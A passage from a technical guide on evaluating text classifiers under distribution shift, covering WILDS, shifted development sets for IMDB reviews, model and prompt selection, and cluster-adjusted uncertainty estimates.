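New text from the setting where the model will be used can reveal every kind of shift at once, including changes in class proportions, which none of the other constructions reliably reproduces. Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independent samples of such text over any split of old data. They consider biased splits a substitute for developers who cannot get these samples.

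The developer should draw texts at random from the incoming stream, label them by the same written rules as the training data, delete copies of training texts and divide the rest by group into development and test data. The draw should be random because a sample of only clear cases would give too high a score, and a sample of only cases on which the current model is unsure would give too low a score. Labelling takes the most work. If one person can label 60 reviews an hour, 2,000 reviews take about 33 hours, and twice that if two people label each review.

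### The design of WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh et al., 2020) presents ten datasets that combine several of these constructions. The tasks range from recognising animals in wildlife photographs to rating product reviews, and each dataset records where every example came from. Most have two development sets, one with the same origins as the training data and one with a shift similar but not identical to that of the test set. In the wildlife dataset, the training, shifted development and test photographs come from different cameras. In a satellite image dataset, the training images date from before 2013, the development images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 or later.

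Koh and colleagues use the shifted set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Because this set shares no cameras with the test set, the test still measures performance on unfamiliar cameras. The other development set helps with diagnosis, like the training dev set that Ng recommends.

The new examples may also be harder in themselves. Koh and colleagues tested this with a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Accuracy was 77.1% on new images from the training regions and 51.2% on images from other regions, a gap of 26 points. They then replaced some of the training images with half of the images from the other regions and trained a new model. On the remaining half, the new model scored 63.3% and the original scored 49.6%. The gap on the same images was only 14 points, so a good part of the original 26 probably came from harder photographs.

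Two of the datasets involve classifying text by its content or tone. In the first, a model predicts an Amazon review's star rating from its text. WILDS's *get started* page lists five labelled sets for this task: a training set, a development and a test set with the same origins as the training set, and a shifted development and test set. None of the 5,008 reviewers in the training set appears in the shifted test set. DistilBERT predicted the right rating for 71.9% of the reviews in the shifted test set. But when Koh and colleagues ranked the reviewers by the model's accuracy on their reviews, accuracy at the 10th percentile was only 53.8%.

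Koh and colleagues found a similar spread among reviewers who also appear in the training data, so unfamiliarity with the reviewers does not seem to explain the low figure. Some people's star ratings are harder to predict from their words, and having seen other reviews by the same person does not help much. Chance also adds to the spread. If each reviewer had 50 reviews and the model were equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile would still be about 64%. Koh and colleagues' result resembles what Geva and colleagues found on MNLI, the largest of their three datasets.

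The second dataset, CivilComments, has about 450,000 comments on online articles, and the task is to recognise toxic ones. Koh and colleagues divided it by article, so that all comments on an article are in the same split. They also recorded whether each comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Combining each identity with the two labels gives 16 overlapping groups.

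| DistilBERT on CivilComments | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 92.3% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy on the worst group | 50.5% | 56.0% |

The development set predicted the average almost perfectly, and someone who looked only at the average would have thought the model ready. The same set also contained clear evidence of the failure, but it was visible only because of the extra annotation, which no choice of split could have replaced. Koh and colleagues suspect that the failure arises because the model associates some identities with toxicity, but they point out that annotators may also disagree more often about comments that mention certain groups.

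WILDS is more useful as a design example than as evidence of how often shifts hurt performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large performance drop. They describe other datasets with real shifts that they left out because the drop was small.

An update to WILDS added unlabelled texts, including some from the reviewers in the shifted Amazon sets, and kept the labelled sets unchanged. Methods that learn from the unlabelled data have had limited success on the updated benchmark. GLUE-X and BOSS have since extended tests on shifted data to more language tasks. BOSS has three outside test sets for each task, so a developer can use one as a shifted development set and keep the other two for testing.

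### A recipe for IMDB

The following steps make a development set of new films from IMDB's training half and add a second website. The sizes are suggestions.

1. *Find each review's film.* The README, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, explains that the web address for review 200 is on line 200 of a separate file and leads to the film's page. It does not specify whether the count starts at 0 or 1, and a mistake would assign many reviews to the wrong film. If a review numbered 0 exists, its address has to be on the first line. Reading ten reviews that name their film is a good check.
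2. *Combine the lists.* Positive and negative reviews have separate address files. A developer who groups each file by itself would leave many films on both sides of the split.
3. *Hold out whole films.* Shuffle the films and move them to the development set until it has about 5,000 reviews. No film has more than 30, so these will cover at least 167 films.
4. *Keep a same-film set.* Draw 2,500 of the remaining 20,000 reviews at random. If a drawn review's film has no other review left in training, put it back and draw another.
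5. *Add another website.* Collect 2,000 reviews with at most ten per film, and record each film's title and year.
6. *Remove shared films.* Delete from the new reviews every film that occurs anywhere in IMDB.

| Set | Reviews | Films also in training? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 17,500 | – | Fitting the model |
| Same-film | 2,500 | All | Measuring the effect of shared films |
| New-film | 5,000 | None | Choosing settings for new films |
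| Second website | 2,000 | None | Finding failures on a new source |
| IMDB test half | 25,000 | None | One final estimate |

The difference between the same-film and new-film scores estimates how much the model relies on particular films. At an accuracy of 86%, this difference has a standard error of about 0.85 points, so a gap of less than about 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger because reviews of the same film are related. The developer should leave films with a single review out of this comparison, because they can appear only in the new-film set.

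A developer who also trains on IMDB's 50,000 unlabelled reviews needs to delete any that discuss a held-out film. The README does not, and could not, specify a separation between the films in these reviews and those in a home-made development set. These reviews also have an address file, which the developer can use to find the overlap. It makes sense to check them against the test half at the same time.

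Matching films between websites by title alone is unreliable, because two well-known films are called *Solaris* (1972 and 2002), and a foreign film may appear under its original title on one site and in translation on the other. Matching on year as well solves the first problem, and a list of alternative titles helps with the second. It is easiest to choose films released in 2012 or later, which cannot occur in the IMDB dataset because it was published in 2011. Using only these films would change the period as well as the website, so it is better to take half of the reviews from older films that are missing from the dataset and score the two halves separately.

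Rotten Tomatoes is a convenient second source because labelled sentences from its reviews are publicly available. Li and colleagues used a version with 1,101 development sentences and 2,210 test sentences, labelled on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. They counted 0 and 1 as negative, 3 and 4 as positive, and dropped the neutral 2. They do not report checking for films that also occur in IMDB, which would be difficult because a single sentence often does not mention the film's title. Full reviews with titles are therefore worth the extra work. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 1,101 sentences is at least 1.2 points, and dropping the neutral ones increases it.

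After choosing the settings, the developer retrains the model on all 25,000 reviews in the training half and measures its performance on the test half. This estimates how well the model will perform on reviews of new films on IMDb. An equally sound estimate for new websites would require a third website, because the second has already influenced the choice of settings.

### When a new source uses different labels

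A lower score on the second website may come from how its reviews are labelled rather than from a weakness in the classifier. Suppose the classifier was trained on IMDB, where a review with four stars out of ten counts as negative. Another site uses five stars, and its users give two to films they call "watchable". If the developer labels two-star reviews negative, the classifier will get many of them "wrong" by classifying them as mildly favourable, as a careful reader might.

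RVL-CDIP shows how easily this can happen. Its creators never published definitions of the sixteen categories, so *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* inferred them from the documents, and found receipts in the "budget" category and business cards under "resume". Three other teams had meanwhile built outside data to test classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP, and between them they included receipts and business cards as documents that belong to none of the categories. A good model should be unsure about such documents in these tests, so one that confidently called a business card a résumé would score worse for following its training labels.

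Wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect. The auditors reviewed all 400,000 documents and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong. LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a page's text, layout and image, scored 83.7% on the 1,002 outside documents when trained on the original labels and 97.2% when trained on the corrected ones. Almost all of the gain came from handwritten pages, where accuracy rose to 93% from between 16% and 31%. With the original labels, the model had classified most of these pages as letters, memos, presentations or scientific reports.

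This gain came from both correcting mistakes and applying consistent definitions, and the audit does not separate the two. Either way, a developer who saw only the 83.7% might have concluded that the model could not handle modern documents and tried to make it more robust. The archive's own test set showed little sign of the problem, since correcting its labels and the training labels raised the score there by only 2.7 points.

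Differences in labelling can also hide a failure. The auditors included only unambiguous examples in their outside set, which covers twelve of the sixteen categories. They also tested ten models that had never been trained on RVL-CDIP and chose among the category names. All ten did better on the outside documents than on the archive's test set. CLIP, which compares images with text, scored 43.7% on the test set and 82.7% on the outside documents, and the language model Llama 4 Maverick scored 67.6% and 87.8%. The outside documents were evidently easier to match to the category names, so DiT's fall of almost 22 points probably understates what it lost by moving to a new source. A developer can likewise test a model that was not trained on either source to gauge roughly whether the second is easier or harder than the first.

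A more direct check is to write down one labelling rule and apply it to 200 texts from each source without looking at their existing labels. Suppose the existing labels disagree with the rule for 3% of the IMDB reviews and 9% of the texts from the second website. A model that followed the rule perfectly would score 97% on the first and 91% on the second, a six-point drop caused entirely by labelling. With 200 texts, the 9% estimate has a standard error of two points, so the check can detect only a large difference in labelling. If there is one, the developer should relabel the second source by the same rule before using it to judge any model.

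## Choosing among models, settings and prompts

The candidate that scores best on one development set may not score best on another. Suppose a developer trains four sentiment classifiers on IMDB reviews, then scores each on 2,500 reviews held out at random and on 2,000 reviews from a second website. The figures are invented.

| Candidate | Random development set | Second website |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89.4% | 74.0% |
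| B | 89.1% | 80.5% |
| C | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| D | 80.3% | 70.6% |

Someone with only the random set would choose A, but C beats A by 9.5 points on the second website. D comes last on both sets, so either one is enough to rule it out.

A and B are tied on the random set, where a score near 89% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, but they are 6.5 points apart on the second website. C scores about two points lower than A on the random set, perhaps because it doesn't use the names of actors and characters that help A with familiar films.

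### Models that tie on a random set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, study ties like the one between A and B. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which of these models it produces. The models may behave very differently on other data.

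A and C illustrate another problem, a conflict between the two goals. A model needs a shortcut that fails elsewhere to get the highest score on the random set, so every model trained for that score will tend to share this fault. With underspecification, by contrast, some of the tied models may already be sound, and the developer only needs data on which they score differently from the others.

To test this on text, D'Amour and colleagues took five copies of BERT, pretrained with different random seeds, and trained each copy 20 times on MNLI, the sentence-pair task. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI's own evaluation data. The researchers then ran 12 stress tests on them. One was HANS, where a model fails if it assumes that sentences with the same words agree in meaning. Others added spelling errors or meaningless phrases such as "and true is true".

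On most of these tests the models differed by much more than one point. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with MNLI accuracy was between −0.07 and 0.18 for nine of the 12 tests, and the highest was 0.43, for one of the spelling tests. Accuracies on the stress tests also correlated weakly with one another, except for some pairs that test for the same weakness. A model chosen because it handles misspelled text well may therefore do badly on HANS.

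Low correlations are partly to be expected, because the 100 models were within one point of each other and there was little real difference to rank. The experiment shows that developers can't use a random set to choose among nearly equal models, but it doesn't show whether they could use one to tell a model at 84% from one at 74%. In two other tasks, accuracy had little or no relation to how far a model relied on gender stereotypes about occupations, so a developer could look for a model that relies on them less without expecting to lose much accuracy.

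### Three selection rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing settings is itself a learning problem and needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. The paper compares three rules for choosing them. It uses "domain" for what this reference calls a source.

- *Training-domain validation.* Hold out part of every training domain at random, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
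- *Leave-one-domain-out validation.* Score each setting by leave-one-source-out evaluation on the training domains, then retrain on all of them with the best setting. This assumes that training and test domains are draws from one wider population of domains.
- *Test-domain validation.* Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. This needs no assumption about how the domains relate, but it needs labelled data from a domain that is supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and don't accept it as a valid way to compare methods.

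Their experiment, DomainBed, used seven collections of images, each with several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same kinds of object. For each of nine training methods, they hid one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings and applied all three rules. They did all of this three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains for the plainest method, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which pools the training data and minimises the average loss. The last column is an average calculated from their results.

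| Selection rule | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Random validation beat leave-one-domain-out validation by 3.2 points across seven datasets, but by only 0.8 points when Colored MNIST is excluded. The overall result is therefore weaker evidence against shifted development sets than it seems. Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits with three domains. A digit's colour predicts its label in each domain, but the strength of the association varies, and in one domain it is reversed. With one domain hidden for the test and another left out for validation, each model trains on a single domain, so it can't learn from its training data that colour is unreliable.

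Even the oracle gained only about two points over random validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take this as a sign that selection could improve, not that random validation is the right rule. The small differences may not hold for text, since every dataset in the experiment contains images.

The selection rule can also change which training method looks best. *Invariant risk minimisation* looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Its average accuracy was one point below ERM's with training-domain validation and 0.3 points above it with the oracle. Almost all of this improvement came from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2%. A researcher who chose settings on the test domain without saying so could therefore report a gain that a developer without such data would not get. No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of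 the three rules.

A fourth rule is to keep one whole domain for validation only, as WILDS does with its shifted development sets. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) applies this rule to hospital data. Some of its experiments add an artificial feature that agrees with the label in up to 90% of training cases on average, half of validation cases and a tenth of test cases. A model that relies on the feature therefore loses accuracy in validation. The rule depends on the validation domain differing from the training data in the same direction as the test domain. A developer can arrange this in an artificial dataset but can't guarantee it when the validation data come from a second website.

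Selection can also take into account how differently a model represents the domains. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, choose the model with the lowest value of

0.8 · classification loss + 0.2 · discrepancy between domains

after setting aside candidates with very low or very high classification loss. They tested it against training-domain validation with 12 training methods. On one image dataset their rule chose a better model for seven of the 12, but average accuracy over all 12 fell by about 0.4 points, because the losses were larger than the gains. On another it chose better for eight and raised the average by about 0.5 points. These results are too mixed to justify the extra work for most developers.

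### Selection by the worst group

Each of these rules can use either the average score or the worst score. Suppose one setting scores 91%, 89% and 63% on three left-out websites and another scores 81%, 80% and 76%. The first setting has the better average, 81% to 79%, but it will get more than a third of the labels wrong on a site like the third one.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classification, defines the goal as the classifier f that achieves

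min over f of max over e of Rᵉ(f)

Here e is an environment, a source of text such as formal book reviews or informal tweets, and Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss of f on texts from that source. The maximum is over every source on which the classifier will be judged. A developer can only take it over the sources at hand, so a classifier that scores well on even the worst of three websites may still do badly on a fourth.

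The same idea applies to groups within one source. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that knowing which group each example belongs to matters much more for choosing a model than for training it. They matched the best existing methods by dropping or reweighting training examples so that classes or groups counted equally. A developer who can annotate groups in only a few thousand texts should therefore start with the development set.

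Average accuracy is not enough for choosing a robust classifier, as results on the online comments in WILDS showed. If a group makes up 1% of the comments, a model that is 20 points more accurate on that group and equally accurate on the rest raises average accuracy by only 0.2 points, which a developer could easily overlook.

Small groups, however, make the worst-group score unreliable. An accuracy of 80% measured on 50 comments has a standard error of 5.7 points. With many groups of that size, the lowest score is partly due to chance, and the model with the highest worst-group score may only have been luckier than the others. Developers can reduce the problem by merging very small groups or collecting more examples for them before comparing models.

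### Evidence that the ranking often survives

A strong argument for random development sets is that a developer only needs the right ranking of candidates to choose a model, and these sets can provide it even if every score is too high. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of a wide range of models before and after a shift, and found a strong correlation on variants of two standard photo collections, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. The correlation held across model designs, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

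The relation is close to a straight line after a *probit* transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose the line for some new source is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the new source) = Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the random set) − 0.5

Models that score 85%, 90% and 95% on the random set would then score about 70%, 78% and 87% on the new source. The random-set scores overestimate accuracy on the new source by 8 to 15 points, but they put the models in the right order. An improvement from 85% to 90% on the random set would correspond to a larger gain on the new source, about eight points.

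Mania and Sra offer an explanation for such lines that rests on two conditions. The first is that a stronger model rarely gets a text wrong that a weaker one gets right. If this never happened, the stronger model would score at least as high as the weaker one on any other mixture of the same texts. The second is that each kind of text is about as likely to occur in the new data as in the old. A new website that consists mostly of one-line comments would violate the second condition.

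Miller and colleagues used only images for these correlations, but some evidence from text points the same way. In Liu and Dorr's word-division experiments, random splits predicted the order of the models slightly more often than adversarial splits did. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's loss on familiar data predicts its loss on unfamiliar data better than several measures of its internal geometry do. This support is modest because the paper does not compare familiar data with a shifted development set.

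Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They trained language models from two families on 128 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset much like MNLI, and tested them on SNLI and seven other datasets. The table shows average accuracy over three runs for three of those seven. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | SNLI (training source) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
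|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2% | 78.6% | 74.1% | 50.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 94.3% | 78.2% | 68.8% | 49.5% |
| OPT 13B | 95.3% | 82.0% | 70.2% | 48.6% |
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 90.6% | 70.7% | 56.9% | 64.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 80.4% | 61.4% | 54.7% | 54.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

The models rank almost the same on SNLI as on MNLI, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation with MNLI drops to 0.54 for SciTail, which consists of science questions, and to −0.11 for PAWS, where the sentences in a pair share most of their words whether or not they mean the same. The largest OPT model beats the largest OLMo 2 model by 16 points on SciTail and loses to it by 20 on PAWS. The evidence is limited to seven models with small training sets, but in this case a random set would have been a good guide to the models' order on SNLI and useless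 for PAWS.

### When the ranking breaks

Higher accuracy on familiar data sometimes even goes with lower accuracy on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) first found this in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Camelyon17 is one of the datasets where Miller and colleagues had found a weaker relation. Teney, Oh and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks with different seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Within most networks, more passes brought slightly higher accuracy on familiar images and lower accuracy on new ones.

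Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks on one graph and included only models trained for all ten passes, though these models' accuracy on familiar images varied little. The trade-off became obvious only with a training method designed to produce very different models, so a developer who compares a few ordinary models may see little of it.

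Teney and colleagues then tested five more datasets and found inverse relations, to different extents, in four. One of these, WildTime-arXiv, is a text task in which models classify scientific papers by subject and are tested on papers from a different period. The team trained models by several methods, with ten seeds each, and scored them after every pass through the training data. The checkpoint with the best accuracy on papers from the training period was often not the best on papers from the new period, and the same trade-off appeared between methods. In such cases, following the TensorFlow tutorial's advice to stop training when development accuracy stops rising would lead to the wrong checkpoint if the development set is random.

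Other researchers' published results also fit this account. On three sentence-pair benchmarks with severe shifts, Teney and colleagues noticed that better scores on familiar data went with worse scores on new data. The same researchers' question-answering experiments, which had milder shifts, showed the usual positive relation.

The kind of shift probably matters as much as its size. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where the new data come from a part of the input space that training did not cover, from *correlation shift*, where a spurious association in the training data changes or reverses. Going from long reviews to one-line comments would be a diversity shift, and a model that classifies ordinary reviews better may well classify short ones better too. Under a correlation shift, such as good reviews of a Seagal film, relying more on the actor's name makes a model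 do better on the old data and worse on the new.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Sanyal and colleagues that noisy data together with irrelevant features can turn the usual positive relation negative. Auditors judged about a tenth of the labels in RVL-CDIP wrong. A developer whose training labels are that unreliable has an extra reason to check the ranking on new data.

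A developer can find out which case applies by scoring many candidates, including checkpoints from different stages of training, on both a random and a shifted set, then plotting one score against the other. Teney and colleagues describe five patterns, four of them from a large study by Wenzel and colleagues. The advice in the last column is an inference from these patterns.

| Pattern across candidates | Likely cause | How to choose |
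|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise together | Mild shift | By the random set, which is usually larger |
| Equal random scores, different shifted scores | Underspecification | By the shifted set |
| No clear relation | Underspecification in a harder task | By the shifted set |
| Low shifted scores for every candidate | Severe shift | Collect data from the new source |
| One score falls as the other rises | A shortcut that misleads on the new data | By the shifted set, accepting a lower random score |

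When both a random and a shifted development set are available, it is often sensible to use the random set to discard clearly bad candidates and the shifted set to choose among the rest. The cutoff on the random set should be lenient. In the invented table at the start of this section, keeping only candidates within one point of the best random score would have discarded C.

### Reusing a development set

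The best-scoring model's development score tends to overstate its accuracy, even when the development set perfectly resembles the data to come. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 85%, and a developer scores them on 500 examples. Each score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the true accuracy. The best-scoring model will therefore score about 88%, although it is no more accurate than the others.

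| Equally good candidates | Inflation with 500 examples | Inflation with 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |

These figures assume that the models' errors are independent. Real candidates tend to fail on the same difficult texts, so their scores rise and fall together, which gives none of them an advantage. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The inflation also shrinks when the candidates differ in quality, because the choice then depends mostly on quality. The developer can get an unbiased estimate by scoring the winner once on fresh data.

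A setting can also score well on a shifted development set by luck, or because it suits the particular source of that set, and more examples from the same source do not fix the second problem. Suppose the second website has only short reviews, and a developer finds after 50 attempts that accuracy there is highest when the model reads just the first 40 words. The improvement would appear again on new reviews from that site. But the same setting would lower accuracy on a third website where long reviews often end with the verdict.

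Boglioni and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in the sentence-pair task. At several points during training, they used a model's accuracy on its training source, s, to predict its accuracy on another dataset d, then took the difference between the actual and the predicted value:

e_d = s_d − f_d(s)

A positive e_d means that the model does better on d than expected from its ordinary accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues found that the correlation in e_d between datasets was positive for some pairs and negative for others, and that the sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. If tuning for one shift helped with shifts in general, the correlations should be consistently positive. The study tested only sentence-pair tasks and models of up to 32 billion parameters, but the result is a good reason to develop on several shifted sets.

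With images, a setting that must work for several domains can't fit each one as closely. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much accuracy rises when researchers choose settings on the test domain instead of a random validation set. For three domains of one dataset, the average gain was 1.26 points when each domain had its own setting, 0.84 when two domains shared a setting and 0.72 when all three did. Gains also declined in three other groups of domains, from starting values between 0.07 and 0.82 points. These small gains are further evidence that choosing settings on a random set can sometimes work nearly as well as choosing them on data from the target.

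Access to the test set needs a limit for the same reasons. Under their oracle rule, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow each method 20 evaluations on the test domain, one per setting. They always score the final checkpoint so that nobody can use the test data to decide when to stop training. They also mention a technique from differential privacy, in which a program adds random noise to each accuracy before showing it to the developer. The noise hides small differences, which are the most likely to be due to chance.

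A small team can use a simpler procedure in which one colleague keeps the test labels and runs the scoring, and the developer names a single model, with its settings and threshold, before asking for a score. The colleague records every request, and the team publishes the number of requests with the result. If the developer changes the model because of a disappointing score, that test set has become a development set, and the next estimate must come from other data. A team with 10,000 test reviews could divide them by film into four equal parts and use one for each release. At 85% accuracy, each part would still give a standard error of about 0.7 points.

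### Choosing a prompt

A developer who prompts a language model may not train anything, but still has to choose the instruction and any worked examples. This choice matters a great deal, since Fomin's four instructions had very different detection rates.

Prompts are quick to write, so developers often try many of them on few labelled texts. If a developer tested 30 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 85%, on the same 100 texts, the highest score would be about 7 points too high with independent errors, and between 3 and 4 points too high with a correlation of 0.75 between the prompts' errors. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also warns that when data is scarce, an optimised prompt's score may not reliably predict its performance on new texts.

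The risk grows when software writes the prompts. In a typical system, one language model comments on the errors that a prompt produces, and the system repeatedly uses these comments to rewrite the prompt. The texts used to find those errors become training data. *DLPO* (2025) reports a gap of roughly 10 points between an optimised prompt's accuracy on those texts and on a validation set. The developer therefore needs a development set that the optimiser never sees and that shares no films with the texts it does see. The development set should also exclude films used in the prompt's worked examples, because a sample review of *Jaws* may help the model classify other reviews of *Jaws*.

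A separate random sample is still not enough if the prompt has to work on new sources. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, use the term *prompt distributional overfitting* for a prompt that improves on its training distribution while its disadvantage on other data grows. They point out that such a prompt may keep doing well on held-out samples from the original source. One cause is that optimisers add rules that fit only a few examples. In a task about counting objects, "list each item one by one" is a broad rule, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" is a narrow one. Fu and colleagues define a prompt's inefficiency as

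I(p) = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)

where the scope of a rule, between 0 and 1, is how relevant it is to a typical input. A long prompt full of narrow rules has a high value. Their system cannot measure scope directly, so it asks a language model to sort each proposed correction into general rules, patches for single cases and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also checks whether each rewrite has made the prompt longer or narrower and, if so, asks for a shorter or more general version.

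On reasoning tasks with shifted test data, prompts from this system were up to 11.8% more accurate than those from TextGrad, an earlier optimiser, and up to 16.5% more accurate than those from REVOLVE, another earlier optimiser. These figures compare optimisers with each other, so they do not measure how much accuracy an optimised prompt loses on data from a new source.

Li (2025) also says in *DRO-InstructZero* that prompts tuned on one distribution often fail to transfer. Her method searches for the prompt with the best worst-case result over all distributions within a certain distance of the development data. She reports a gain of about 25 points on a debugging task under a shift, while a task that was already stable stayed above 96%. Debugging and reasoning are unlike sentiment classification, where a language model can already recognize praise and a prompt may help less. Developers of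 text classifiers will have to measure the effect on their own data.

For film reviews, an optimiser might respond to a few errors by adding the line "Reviews that mention Steven Seagal are usually negative." That rule would raise the score on a random development set, but probably not on a set of reviews of new films from another website. To see whether such additions are worth keeping, the developer can score the optimised prompt and a short, plain instruction on both sets. If the optimised prompt scores higher only on the random set, the plain one is the safer choice for new sources.

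People can read a prompt, unlike the weights of a trained network, so a developer can delete every rule that names a film, an actor or a website and score the prompt again. But the prompt doesn't show what the language model learned about particular films in pretraining, so the new films in the development set should, where possible, have been released after the model's training data ends.

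## Uncertainty and decision thresholds with few sources

The standard errors given so far treat each review as an independent trial. This makes them too small for a shifted development set, which often has many reviews of each film and comes from only one or two websites. The number of films and websites limits what a developer can learn from the set, however many reviews it contains. Having few sources also makes it hard to choose a decision threshold, because a classifier may give all texts from a new source higher or lower scores.

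### Many reviews of few films

A classifier that mistakes the vocabulary of horror films for criticism will probably get several favourable reviews of the same horror film wrong. Let r be the correlation between its errors on two reviews of the same film, and suppose that every film has m reviews. Each error is then correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the measured accuracy by the *design effect*:

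1 + (m − 1) · r

The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. This factor comes from survey research, where people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Anglin (2026) applies it to text classifiers in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*.

For example, a classifier might score 90% on 2,500 reviews, 25 for each of 100 films, with a correlation of r = 0.1 between errors on reviews of the same film. If the reviews were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 percentage points and the 95% margin 1.96 times that, or about 1.2 points. The correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, which widens the margin to 1.2 × √3.4, or about 2.2 points. The 2,500 reviews therefore give about the same precision as 735 independent ones.

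| Films | Reviews per film | Total reviews | Design effect | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 1.2 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.4 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 3.4 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 250 | 25,000 | 25.9 | 1.9 points |

Labelling ten times as many reviews of the same 100 films barely reduces the uncertainty. Spreading the original 2,500 reviews over 500 films reduces it more and requires no extra labelling.

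Even an r of 0.1 means that, at 90% accuracy, the classifier's accuracy varies from film to film with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. Because r describes errors rather than labels, it can be close to zero when every reviewer hated a film, provided the classifier recognises hostility equally well whatever the film.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024; not the Miller of *Accuracy on the Line*) measured the effect on three question-answering benchmarks. Two of them have several questions about each passage of text, and the third, MGSM, has the same mathematics questions in ten languages. The last column is derived from the design effect and is approximate because the passages have different numbers of questions.

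| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error, ignoring groups | Standard error, with groups | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |

Even a tiny r matters when groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares language models on 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. For one pair of models, the correlation within subjects (r) was only 0.0002, but it increased the variance of the difference between the models by 19%. The 19% is uncertain because there are so few subjects, and resampling them gave a range from no increase to 64%.

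A developer does not have to estimate r to get the right standard error. Miller recommends a formula that is nearly equivalent to this one:

standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ over films of ( Σ over the film's reviews of (s − s̄) )² )

Here n is the number of reviews, s is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the overall accuracy. The formula adds up the deviations within each film before squaring, so they partly cancel out if errors are unrelated within films but produce a large total if errors occur together. To compare two models on the same reviews, the developer replaces s with the difference between the models' scores on each review. This usually gives a smaller standard error than treating the two accuracies as separate measurements, because the models tend to misclassify the same reviews.

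### Resampling whole films

Measures such as F1 have no simple formula for the standard error. For these, developers can use the *cluster bootstrap*, which imitates the collection of new development sets:

1. Draw 100 films at random from the 100 in the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some films come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the reviews of the drawn films, repeating those of any film drawn more than once, and calculate the score.
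3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing single reviews instead of whole films would treat reviews of the same film as independent and make the range too narrow. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library with a function that draws whole groups.

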